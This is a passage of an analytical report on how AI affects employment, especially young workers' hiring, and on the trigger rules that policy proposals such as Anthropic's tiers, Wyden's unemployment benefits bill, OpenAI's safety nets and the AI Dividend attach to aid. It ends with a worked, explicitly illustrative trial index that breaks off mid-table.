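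The lab's latest analysis, dated October 14, 2026, reached much the same conclusion, finding no connection between measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). An earlier follow-up by the lab's researchers, which adjusted for other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations, also found no link with total employment.

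The historical comparison is reassuring about the past three years but is little help in predicting the next few. Computers took decades to change the workplace, so AI could start just as slowly and still have very large effects later.

Yale's finding does not contradict Stanford's. Workers aged 22 to 25 were 7.4% of employment in the dashboard's sample, and about 57% of that age group in the payroll study worked in the two most exposed occupation groups. Young workers in those occupations are therefore about 4% of all workers, so a 19% shortfall among them is less than 1% of total employment. Brookings says the method might miss a small disruption but would detect a very large one.

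### Other explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. They tested several other explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in some other respect. The table covers firms with records since 2018 and compares growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed occupations from November 2022 to June 2026. The 95% ranges are calculated from the study's standard errors.

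| Adjusted for | Gap (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

**Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, so a hiring slump could be a delayed effect of higher rates. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the gap unchanged, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. However, the sensitivity scores come from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries such as construction, so the adjustment may not capture how the 2022 increases affected software or consulting firms.

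Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. A 2022 tax change stopped companies from immediately deducting research costs, including software development, which made programmers more expensive to employ. If either the cutbacks or the tax change explained the gap, it would be concentrated in technology. But the estimate barely changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed computer occupations, and it was only slightly smaller when they removed technology firms.

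Over-hiring may have gone beyond technology, though. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 trend implies. The researchers name higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring as possible causes. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, and the rest of the shortfall depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued.

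**Remote work.** Beginners may learn less when their colleagues are at home, which would make firms less willing to hire them. Lambert and Schindler, using online career profiles and job postings, found that remote work explained the falling share of junior hires in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied their method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found a link with AI exposure. They also found the gap in jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found some support for the remote-work explanation in survey data, where graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 had some relationship with the availability of remote work.

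The most serious challenge to the AI explanation is that adjusting for degrees halves the gap. The pandemic disrupted schools and colleges, so employers may have become warier of recent graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is also good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect. The data can't separate these two explanations, partly because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations. The gap also appears in occupations where few workers have degrees, which is hard to explain by worse college teaching.

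Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. In the payroll data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. That gain was gone by November 2022, and the measure has fallen another 17 points since. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have stopped at the 2018–2019 level. This is reasonable, but the decline was about as fast before ChatGPT's release (about 0.45 points a month) as after it (0.40). Their argument therefore depends on 2018–2019 having been normal, and two years is a short baseline.

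Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't is a more direct test, but the results so far conflict. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, cited in the Stanford lab's summary of other research, found that junior employment fell sharply at US firms that adopted AI, relative to other firms. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar age pattern, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so even a clear difference between the two groups might have another cause.

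Studies of graduates also conflict, though less than they seem to. *Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau paper, finds that among graduates with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because these graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. A graduate who takes a lower-paying job lowers average earnings without adding to unemployment. That would also explain how earnings could fall when Stanford finds little change in pay within occupations.

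Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* says that the evidence is inconclusive and that it is too early to claim harm to particular groups. But the gap in young people's hiring seems real, at least in white-collar industries, because payroll records and two separate surveys point to it. AI could account for anywhere from a small part of the gap to nearly all of it.

### What a recession would do to the gap

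Briggs found that earlier automation eliminated routine jobs mainly in recessions. If AI does the same, the employment gap between exposed and unexposed occupations can separate its effect from ordinary layoffs only when a recession hits both groups equally. The 2020 recession hit unexposed occupations harder because people in exposed jobs could mostly work from home, which largely explains the 13-point rise in their relative employment. If AI had eliminated 10% of the most exposed young workers' jobs that spring, the gap would still have moved about 3 points in their favor.

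A recession centered on finance or business services could push the gap the other way and produce a false alarm, and slow hiring without a recession might too. Rodgers and Kassens of the St. Louis Fed argue that young workers are suffering from an ordinary business-cycle problem, in which employers neither hire nor fire. Exposed jobs are especially vulnerable to this because more of their entrants start at 22 or later, after college. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap is similar among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree.

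The Stanford data start in 2018 and Anthropic's comparison starts in 2016, so the only recession either covers is that of 2020. The household survey is much older, so a designer could apply today's exposure scores to the occupations of 2001 and 2008 and measure how the gap changed before AI could have affected it. The samples of young workers would be small, but even a rough range would be better than assuming that the business cycle doesn't affect the gap.

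### No threshold with an action attached

As of early December 2026, none of the three groups appears to have published a threshold that would trigger a specified action. Anthropic's 1 point is the smallest effect its method can detect, not a trigger for action. The company has also sorted policy ideas into tiers by severity of disruption, but its March paper does not link the exposure measure to those tiers.

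Stanford's Takeoff Tracker, a separate part of its indicators project, comes closest to an early-warning index with preset trigger levels. It applies preset rules to 12 national series and grades each for evidence that AI is causing explosive economic growth. In May 2026, it graded the evidence as absent in seven series, mild in three and strong in two. The grades don't trigger any action, and they concern growth rather than job loss. One of the two series graded strong was capital owners' share of national income, which was rising long before modern AI.

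A trigger based on Stanford's payroll gap would need a fixed method. The study's original headline figure for July 2025 was 13%, from a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. The simpler calculation that Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer gives 15% for the same data. The gap would have crossed a 14% threshold only under the simpler calculation. The researchers have also changed how they match occupations to exposure scores and how they fill in job titles, which are missing for about 30% of the sample. ADP owns the records, so a government agency could not recalculate the figure without the company's cooperation.

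The timing of a signal depends as much on the baseline as on the method. A rule triggered by a 10-point fall in exposed young workers' relative employment from its recent peak would have given a signal before ChatGPT existed. If the fall were measured from the 2018–2019 level instead, the signal would have come around the end of 2024, assuming a steady decline. The payroll data cover too few earlier years to show how often relative employment would move that far without AI.

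## Proposals to release aid when AI disrupts jobs

None of the groups tracking AI's effect on jobs has attached an action to its numbers. Four proposals from 2026 start with an action, releasing aid, and need a number to trigger it. Two use the ordinary unemployment rate: the economic policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, and the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), a draft bill by Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon. The other two, OpenAI's "adaptive safety nets" and the "AI Dividend" proposed by Alex Bores, a New York state legislator then running for Congress, would respond to disruption that AI causes.

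| Proposal | Measure | Threshold | Action | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | National unemployment, with other signals to watch | About 5%, about 10%, above historical peaks | Preparation, then more income support, then new kinds of redistribution | A company's recommendations |
| Wyden's bill | State and national unemployment | 8.5% for the longest benefits, with lower steps before it | Up to 52 weeks of benefits | Draft bill, October 2026 |
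| OpenAI's safety nets | "AI-driven disruption" | Undefined | Cash, training and wage insurance | Ideas for discussion |
| Bores's AI Dividend | Participation, pay in affected sectors, productivity without job growth | No numbers | Direct payments | Policy memo, April 2026 |

Wage insurance makes up part of the difference when someone who has lost a job takes a new one at lower pay.

### Anthropic's three tiers

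Anthropic wants the response to grow with the severity of AI-driven disruption. It chose the unemployment rate as the "primary trigger" because it is familiar and published regularly.

The first tier, at about 5% unemployment, covers an economy whose headline figures look normal while AI makes some skills less valuable. The main measure is a capital account for every American, which could hold shares in AI companies and pay for retraining or moving. Anthropic also lists wage insurance, looser occupational licensing, training grants and tax credits for firms that redeploy their workers. The accounts take years to grow, so Anthropic wants them to start before disruption is visible. The 5% figure is therefore not really a threshold, since the case for starting early also applies when unemployment is 4.0%.

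At about 10%, Anthropic would expand unemployment insurance and pay for retraining and job search in the hardest-hit industries. It would also make monthly payments to people who have used up their benefits and to new entrants who still have no job after a documented search. The company would support regulation to slow how quickly firms displace workers, as long as it applied to every firm.

Anthropic calls this tier "recession-level disruption", but few recessions reach it. Unemployment peaked at 7.8% after the 1990–91 recession and at 6.3% after the 2001 recession. In the much deeper recession of 2007–2009, it reached 10% only in October 2009, four months after the recession ended. Even the current Extended Benefits program, which Anthropic criticizes because its triggers can fire late, has an optional trigger at 6.5%. Anthropic presumably wants Congress to reform those triggers well before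 unemployment reaches 10%, but it does not distinguish between when to pass a measure and the level at which the measure should start.

The delay matters most for a limit on the pace of displacement, because the limit does nothing about jobs that are already gone. Income support still helps someone who lost a job six months ago. Starting from today's unemployment rate, about 10 million more people would be unemployed before the limit applied.

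The third tier starts when unemployment exceeds "historical peaks", which could mean 14.8%, the highest monthly rate since 1948, reached in April 2020, or around 25%, the estimated rate in the worst year of the Great Depression. In today's labor force, those rates would mean 25 million and 43 million unemployed people. Duration also matters, because Anthropic describes this tier as unemployment at levels "never before sustained", and the 2020 rate was back below 10% within four months. Anthropic lists possible measures for this tier, including taxes on AI use, a universal basic income and a public fund that owns stakes in AI, but does not yet recommend any of them.

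Anthropic also tells governments to watch labor-force participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of national income, but gives no thresholds for these. If AI eliminated 10 million jobs and everyone who lost one kept looking for work, unemployment would rise to about 9.9%. If half of them stopped looking, it would rise to only about 7.1%, though the job losses would be just as severe. A 7.1% rate would fall between the typical levels Anthropic gives for its first two tiers, and Anthropic sets no boundary between them.

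Anthropic proposes a small government unit to track AI's spread through the economy and flag "the early signals that should trigger a policy response". It doesn't say whether that unit, Congress or anyone else would declare that the country had entered a new tier.

An AI company also has an interest in thresholds that are hard to reach, at least for measures it would have to pay for. Anthropic says it is willing to pay its fair share, and its first tier includes funding the capital accounts with AI companies' shares, but taxes on AI use appear only in its third tier. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill that would start such a tax immediately. The bill, from Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, would charge large AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens, the small units of data that models process, or 3% of their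 AI revenue, whichever raised more. The rates would increase as unemployment rose above 5%, so AI companies would pay higher rates in a recession even if they had not caused it. The money would create jobs in fields such as construction and child care.

### Wyden's ladder of benefits

Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released his bill as a draft on October 23 (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026). It builds on an earlier bill that would have rewritten the triggers for Extended Benefits. The *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (Senator Bennet's office, 2025) lists the earlier bill's series of triggers. The last column of the table below shows when the national rate would have met each condition in the recession that began after December 2007.

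| Condition, using three-month averages | Extra weeks in total | First met |
|---|---|---|
| National rate at least 0.5 points above its low of the past 12 months | 13 | April 2008 |
| State or national rate of at least 5.5% | 13 | July 2008 |
| Rate of at least 6.5% | 26 | December 2008 |
| Rate of at least 7.5% | 39 | February 2009 |
| Rate of at least 8.5% | 52 | April 2009 |

The first condition is the Sahm rule. A state could also get 13 weeks if its insured unemployment rate reached 5%. No official would have to declare an emergency, since the law would set both the formula and the response. By October 2009, when unemployment reached Anthropic's 10% level, people would already have had access to the full 52 weeks for about six months.

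The 2025 bill would also have fixed several faults in the existing program. It would have dropped the look-back, counted people on extended benefits toward the insured unemployment rate, and let recipients finish the weeks already granted even if their state's rate fell. The federal government would have paid the whole cost.

Without the look-back, however, a state whose unemployment rate is normally near 5.5% would pay the extra weeks of benefits almost permanently, rather than only in response to a shock. That may still be reasonable help for people in a weak labor market.

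The ladder is a clear improvement on current law for gradual displacement, but it is still slow. The next table starts from 4.1% unemployment and uses the steady increases that the Sahm rule fails to detect.

| Monthly rise (points) | First extra weeks, current law | First extra weeks, 2025 ladder | 52 extra weeks, 2025 ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Never | 5 years 10 months | 18 years 4 months |
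| 0.03 | 6 years 8 months | 3 years 11 months | 12 years 3 months |
| 0.04 | 5 years | 2 years 11 months | 9 years 2 months |

Unemployment is 4.0% and the Sahm rule has not been triggered, so the ladder would add no weeks of benefits nationally today, no matter how long people's job searches have become.

Press reports agree that the 2026 bill's top step is 52 weeks at 8.5% unemployment, but they differ on whether those weeks include the 26 weeks of regular benefits. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reports that benefits would double to 52 weeks, which implies that they do. In the 2025 ladder, the 52 weeks come on top of regular benefits, for a total of 78, and people would reach a total of 52 weeks at only 6.5% unemployment.

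*Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that displaced workers could get up to 26 more weeks of support under the bill while they retrain. It also cites a Roll Call report that income support could last up to two years. Regular benefits of 26 weeks, 52 extended weeks and 26 weeks of retraining support add up to 104 weeks, or two years, which fits the more generous reading but doesn't prove it.

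The new bill would also raise regular benefits, which do not depend on a trigger. States would have to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits and replace 75% of a worker's average weekly earnings in their best recent quarter, up to a state maximum of at least two thirds of the average weekly wage. Someone who earned $13,000 in that quarter, or $1,000 a week, would get $750 a week if the state's maximum allowed it. The average weekly payment is now $475. States would have until January 2028 to comply.

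A jobseeker's allowance would cover people outside regular unemployment insurance. The 2025 bill set it at $250 a week for 26 weeks, or $6,500 in all. It was open to the self-employed and first-time jobseekers, so it would reach graduates shut out by a hiring freeze. The allowance would last longer when unemployment was high, but the basic 26 weeks would not depend on a trigger.

Blake noted in October that Democrats lacked a Senate majority and that the bill might have little chance in a Republican-controlled committee. Democrats have since won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. Bills not passed by then expire, so Wyden would have to reintroduce his, and the president would still have to sign it.

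### Triggers based on AI disruption

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, published in April 2026, first calls for existing programs, such as unemployment insurance and food assistance, to work properly at scale. Governments would then set up cash payments, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when "AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds". OpenAI does not specify the thresholds or how disruption would be measured.

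The choice of measure could determine whether payments start, even before anyone sets a threshold. A supporter of the payments could choose Stanford's 19% shortfall among exposed young workers, while an opponent could choose national unemployment or employers' own count of AI-related job cuts. OpenAI's wording also requires a measure of AI's own effect, which none of these can isolate.

By June 9, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses, closed submissions and begun reviewing candidates for research grants, according to OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The grants are worth up to $100,000 each, plus credits for using the company's models. OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", so it left out thresholds deliberately, but a legislature would need to add them before it could enact the safety nets.

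Bores names measures but no numbers. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) quotes his memo, which describes direct payments that begin "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers". A tax on AI use, public stakes in leading AI firms and changes to the tax code would fund them. Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* lists three conditions for the payments, joined by "or", so any one of them would apparently be enough:

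- a sustained decline in labor-force participation
- "wage compression in affected sectors"
- a rapid AI-driven increase in productivity without corresponding job growth

Labor force participation falls when a population ages. Suppose that 75% of adults under 65 and 20% of those over 65 are in the labor force. If the older group grows from 22% to 24% of all adults, overall participation drops from 62.9% to 61.8%, even though the rate within each group stays the same. Restricting the measure to people aged 25 to 54 would remove most of this effect but also leave out many of the graduates who cannot find a first job.

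In Bores's plan, "wage compression" seems to mean falling pay, while economists usually use the term for a narrowing gap between high and low pay. Average pay can also rise when lower-paid jobs disappear. If a firm has ten juniors on $60,000 and ten seniors on $120,000, its average is $90,000. If five juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to $100,000 while employment falls by a quarter. A usable measure would have to follow the pay of the same people, or the same kinds of job, over time.

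The third condition may already hold. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter of 2026, while the number of jobs rose only about 0.4% over the year to September. But lower immigration explains part of the slow job growth. Whether the condition is met depends on what counts as "rapid" and on how much of the extra output per worker is due to AI.

A mistake would be expensive because the payments appear to be for the general public. Even $1,000 a year for each of roughly 270 million adults would cost $270 billion, more than 20 times the cost of 26 extra weeks of unemployment benefits for a million people.

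Citizens Union compares the dividend to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down. That is a good argument for passing a law early, while nobody knows how many jobs AI will take. But a fire policy also defines what damage it covers and how much it pays, and Bores's plan needs to do the same before it can work as insurance.

### Sixty years of certifying a cause

A program that pays only when AI causes job loss needs a way to establish the cause. Congress set a similar condition in 1962, when it created Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers who had lost their jobs to imports. The reasoning was that freer trade benefits the country as a whole, so the country owes something to the people freer trade harms.

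The process began when a group of workers, their union, their employer or a state agency petitioned the Department of Labor. Investigators examined the employer's sales and production, and often asked its customers whether they had switched to imported goods. If the department certified the group, each worker then applied to the state for benefits. In the program's later years, these included paid training and income support, which could last up to 130 weeks, counting weeks of regular unemployment benefits.

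The wording of the causal test largely determined how many people got help. Under the 1962 law, imports had to be the major factor in the job losses, and tariff cuts had to be the main reason for the imports. No group of workers qualified until 1969. In 1974 Congress relaxed the test to require only that imports had "contributed importantly", which it defined as being a cause that is "important but not necessarily more important than any other cause". By 1980, more than half a million people a year were receiving payments, many of them laid-off car workers.

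An aid program for AI job loss would require the same choice of wording. Suppose a company lays off 100 of its 500 customer service agents after losing some clients and installing an AI system. The lost clients alone would have led to 60 layoffs, and the AI system accounts for the other 40. None of the 100 workers would qualify if AI had to be the major factor, but all of them probably would if it only had to have contributed importantly. Neither test identifies which 40 workers AI displaced, because no such list exists. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that Osmonbekov describes, uses a third standard and would have the government track layoffs in which AI was a "substantial factor".

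Certification also took time. The law gave the department 60 days to decide on a petition, a limit that fell to 40 in 2002. When Congress opened the program to service workers in 2009, petitions surged and many groups waited months. The department had earlier denied petitions from software workers whose jobs had moved abroad, because it counted software as an "article" only if it came on a physical medium. It changed its position in 2006 after losing in court.

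Trade Adjustment Assistance did not reach many of the people whom imports harmed. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated that for each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, government payments in an area rose by about $58 a person, of which Trade Adjustment Assistance accounted for 23 cents. Medical, retirement and disability programs paid far more, and people did not have to show that imports had harmed them to qualify.

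Workers who did get into the program seem to have benefited. Some of the department's investigators approved more petitions than others, so whether a group got help depended partly on who handled its case. The economist Benjamin Hyman used those differences to compare otherwise similar workers, and found that approval raised their total earnings over the next ten years by about $50,000. This is encouraging for retraining, but the differences between investigators also mean that certification treated comparable workers very differently.

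Congress let the program lapse on July 1, 2022, and the department stopped certifying new groups. Congress had long renewed the program as part of wider bargaining over trade, in which supporters of new trade agreements accepted help for workers in exchange for votes. Unemployment insurance does not depend on such bargaining, and its permanent rules stay in force when Congress fails to act.

It would probably be harder to certify AI as the cause of job losses than imports. Customs officers record imported goods, but nobody records a task moving from an employee to an AI model. Often only the employer has evidence, and it may want either to advertise its use of AI or to hide it. A company that doesn't use AI can also lose customers to a rival that does, and its own records would show only falling sales. If a company freezes hiring instead of laying people off, there is no group of laid-off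 workers to submit a petition.

### Whether aid should depend on the cause

The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* calls for reducing the harm of losing a job "for any reason". A laid-off accountant owes the same rent whether the cause was AI, a merger or high interest rates. If aid does not depend on the cause, two colleagues who lose their jobs in the same week get the same help, and neither has to wait for an investigation. Their employer also has no reason to change its explanation to affect their benefits.

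Such aid can also begin before researchers agree on how AI is affecting employment. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research group, argues that uncertainty about the pace and scale of job losses "is no excuse" for withholding policies that would help workers now. That uncertainty is a serious obstacle for OpenAI's and Bores's triggers, which would release money based on the disputed estimate of AI's effect, but it matters much less for Wyden's ladder.

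The opposing argument is that lasting job loss calls for different help than a recession does. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, concludes that sweeping displacement would require policies other than unemployment insurance. Benefits support people while employers have temporarily stopped hiring. They do much less for a translator if demand for translators never recovers, because another six months of searching for the same work won't lead to a job.

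Anthropic draws a similar distinction between a temporary shock and an "enduring restructuring". After a temporary shock, governments can withdraw support as hiring recovers. If the loss is permanent, Anthropic expects benefits to move toward a common floor, since it becomes harder to justify years of payments based on people's old salaries. It also warns that some short-term measures could do harm if the loss is permanent, by tying incomes more closely to jobs that no longer exist, and expects some of them to be phased out if disruption reaches the third tier.

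This is a strong case for offering different kinds of aid, but a weaker one for testing whether AI caused the job loss. AI layoffs can be temporary. A company might replace its support staff with an AI system, find that customers are unhappy with it, and hire people again a year later. Layoffs with other causes can be permanent, and a miner whose pit closes may need retraining as much as the translator does. Under a causal test, the support staff would qualify for long-term help and the miner would not.

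Wage insurance ties aid more closely to a worker's actual loss. Trade Adjustment Assistance had a version for workers over 50 who took jobs paying no more than $50,000. It paid half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone whose pay fell from $55,000 to $43,000 would have received $6,000 in the first year and $4,000 in the second. Workers who soon found jobs that paid as well received nothing, so nobody had to predict whose skills had permanently lost value.

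Anthropic cites US evidence that wage insurance raised employment enough to pay for itself, through lower spending on unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue. Results from Canada and Germany are less encouraging. Wage insurance does not help people who find no work, or graduates who have no previous wage to compare with their new one.

Cost is the best practical argument for keeping a causal test. Another 26 weeks at the average benefit costs $12,350 a person. Covering all 142,393 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2026 would cost about $1.8 billion, while covering all 1.9 million people who have been out of work for at least 27 weeks would cost about $23 billion. A legislature with little money might reasonably prefer the smaller program, but employers would probably attribute more layoffs to AI once benefits depended on that attribution.

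Wyden's bill combines both approaches. The extended benefits and the jobseeker's allowance would be available whatever the cause of unemployment. The Senate Finance Committee says the retraining payments, called Transition Wages, are for workers "displaced by AI disruption", while Blake says they are for workers displaced by technological change in general. The broader wording would be easier to administer because states would not have to decide whether a scheduling program counted as AI or ordinary software. They would still have to distinguish job losses caused by technology from those caused by weak sales.

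Wyden has proposed a separate tax on data center operators to help pay for worker assistance, and Bores would tax AI use. Neither tax requires workers to prove that AI displaced them, so a government could charge AI companies for part of the cost of adjustment and still pay benefits to everyone who needs them. It could also reserve retraining for people in occupations whose total employment had fallen by a set percentage over several years. That test would admit some people whom AI had not displaced, but a state could apply it using published statistics on the day a worker files a claim.

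## A trial index worked through with numbers

Unlike recession indicators, the AI trackers so far have no thresholds and no past events to judge them by. The table measures lead times from the first month of a recession, and a negative number means the signal came after that month.

| Indicator | Inputs | Threshold | Past events | Errors | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sahm rule | Unemployment rate | 0.5-point rise | 9 recessions, 1960–2022 | No misses; false alarm in 2024 | −2.1 months on average |
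| Michez rule | Unemployment and vacancy rates | 0.3 points | Same 9 | No misses; false alarm in 2024 | −0.8 months on average |
| Chicago Fed index | 85 monthly series | −0.70 | 8 recessions since 1969 | No misses; false alarms in 1989 and 2003 | −2.8 months on average |
| Yield curve | Ten-year and three-month rates | Zero | 9 recessions, 1957–2007 | 2 misses, 2 false alarms | 6 to 17 months |
| California tracker | Benefit claims by AI exposure | None | None | Unknown | Unknown |
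| Stanford payroll gap | Employment by age and exposure | None | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic's measure | Unemployment by exposure | None | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| Yale's measure | Mix of occupations | None | None | Unknown | Unknown |

Even the top half of the table probably overstates how well the method works, because researchers developed most of these rules on US data. The OECD's *Can we predict recessions using only unemployment data* (2026) applied the Sahm rule to 32 countries, with a threshold fitted to each one. The rule caught about two thirds of recessions early, and about a third of its signals were false.

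### Four exposure gaps

The trial index below is an illustration. Nobody publishes it, and its scores are invented. It combines four exposure gaps.

| Component | Source | Delay | Revisions | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, ages 22–25 | ADP payroll records | About three weeks | History changes as firms enter and leave the sample | New firms and most very small ones |
| Hiring, ages 22–25 | Household survey | A few weeks | Small, but the sample is noisy | What happened to people who weren't hired |
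| New unemployment claims | California's benefit records | About two weeks | Late claims added afterwards | New entrants, the self-employed, other states |
| Job postings | Online advertisements | Days | Data firms can change their methods | Jobs filled without an advertisement |

Measuring gaps instead of totals can turn an apparent improvement into a decline. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly note from ADP, that employment in highly exposed occupations was 0.1% higher in July 2026 than a year earlier. Richardson had reported a 0.2% year-over-year fall for June, so exposed occupations seemed to be doing slightly better. But year-over-year growth in the least exposed occupations had picked up more, from 0.6% to 1.1%, so the gap between the two groups widened from −0.8 to −1.0 percentage points.

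**Employment** of young workers shows the clearest gap so far, and the finding does not depend on one exposure score. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other measures of exposure, and with each one, employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen by 10% to 13% since November 2022. The fall was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most, although those states differ in many other ways.

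The public version of these data, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, includes only firms with five years of records, and the lab moves that five-year window forward every month. When the window reaches November 2027, it will no longer contain any months from before ChatGPT's release. An index would instead need a fixed group of firms, such as the study's own panel going back to January 2018.

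**Hiring** should respond before employment does, because a firm that stops recruiting shrinks only as people leave. Payroll records would give a more precise figure, but a fault in ADP's sample would then distort two components. The household survey avoids this problem because it is a separate source, but it is noisier. The 14% fall in job starts that Anthropic found was only just statistically significant, even averaged over more than three years. Over 12 months, the margin of error would be nearly twice as wide. Surveys may also record job changes less accurately than whether someone has a job.

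**Claims** are the only component that picks up layoffs directly. The cutoff for high exposure has little effect on the results. When Hyman and colleagues narrowed it from the top 25% of claims to the top 10%, 5% or 1%, the spikes became sharper but the trends stayed the same. Natural disasters, economic disruptions and seasonal trends also affect claims, according to Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026). Using a gap doesn't always remove these effects. For example, a wildfire that closed hotels and restaurants would raise claims from low-exposure occupations and make the gap look better.

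**Postings** are the fastest component and the easiest to misread. Brookings describes a study by Iscenko and Millet in which postings fell more in exposed occupations, but the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Michaillat and Saez's vacancy indicator for the whole economy would also have given a misleading signal on its own, because it started rising in 2022 and peaked in 2023. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to post more jobs they have less intention of filling.

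The trial index leaves out the gap in unemployment between the most and least exposed workers, even though it measures harm more directly than any of the four measures included. A hiring freeze can go on for a long time before it affects that gap. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, finds that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed workers and by 0.85 among the least exposed. Without the gap, the index may signal a change that turns out to hurt few people, for instance if graduates find equally good work elsewhere.

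### From gaps to scores

The four gaps have different units and different amounts of noise, so the next step puts them on a common scale:

Score = (average gap before ChatGPT − latest gap) ÷ standard deviation of the gap before ChatGPT

A positive score means that exposed occupations are doing worse than they used to. For claims, a rise is a bad sign, so the order of subtraction is reversed.

A series' score depends heavily on whether the designer uses its level or its change over 12 months. In the payroll data, exposed young workers' relative employment rose 13 points to mid-2020, was back at its 2018–2019 level by November 2022, and had fallen another 17 points by June 2026. If it moved in straight lines between those dates, its level in June 2026 was 4.8 standard deviations below the pre-ChatGPT average, but its fall over the latest 12 months was about 4.7 points. Before ChatGPT, 12-month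 changes had a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the 12-month change scores only 0.9.

The trial index uses 12-month changes rather than levels, because a level that has dropped once stays low and can't show whether displacement is continuing or ended two years ago.

Most of that 6-point standard deviation comes from the pandemic, so later changes look ordinary by comparison. Dropping the pandemic would leave only 14 monthly readings of the 12-month change, from January 2019 to February 2020, which is far too few. Extending the baseline past ChatGPT's release might help. The Stanford lab reports that, with the fullest set of statistical controls, the declines become significant only in 2024, and that the earlier ones probably had other causes. If so, 2023 could count as a year without AI displacement. But that would build one answer to the disputed question of cause into the index.

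### How unusual is a reading of 1.4?

Suppose the latest scores are 2.0 for employment, 1.5 for hiring, 0.4 for claims and 1.7 for postings, roughly the pattern a hiring freeze with few layoffs would produce. The index is their average, 5.6 ÷ 4 = 1.4. The scores are weighted equally because principal components would emphasize whatever movement the four gaps share, including any effect of the business cycle.

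How rare such a reading is depends on how closely the components move together. If *r* is their average correlation, the standard deviation of the index is:

√((1 + 3*r*) ÷ 4)

If the components are independent, the index has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a reading of 1.4 is 2.8 standard deviations above its normal level. If the scores follow a normal distribution, chance alone would produce a reading at least that high in about one month in 390.

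| Average correlation | Standard deviation of the index | Chance of 1.4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 in 390 |
| 0.25 | 0.66 | 1 in 58 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 1 in 26 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 1 in 15 |

Independence is not a realistic assumption here. Stanford's employment gap comes from reduced hiring, so the first two components overlap almost by definition. A slump in technology jobs would move all four. The records are also too short to measure the correlation well, because January 2019 to November 2022 contains only about four non-overlapping 12-month changes. A cautious designer would assume a correlation of at least 0.5. With that assumption, a reading that looked like a once-in-30-years event would occur every couple of years.

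### Averaging or requiring three out of four

Another way to combine the components is to require at least three of the four to pass their own thresholds. The Michez rule similarly requires both of its series to move.

To compare the two methods fairly, suppose each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any month. With a correlation of 0.5, the average then needs a threshold of 1.84, and three of the four scores must reach 1.70. The trial scores trigger neither method. If the designer had wrongly assumed the scores were independent, the thresholds would have been 1.16 and 1.08, and both methods would have given a signal, with true false-alarm rates of about 7% and 6% a month.

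The next table shows the chance of a signal in a given month for four kinds of disruption. Each disruption adds a total of 6 to the four scores, so the average rises by 1.5.

| What happens | Average | Three of four |
|---|---|---|
| All four scores rise by 1.5 | 33% | 31% |
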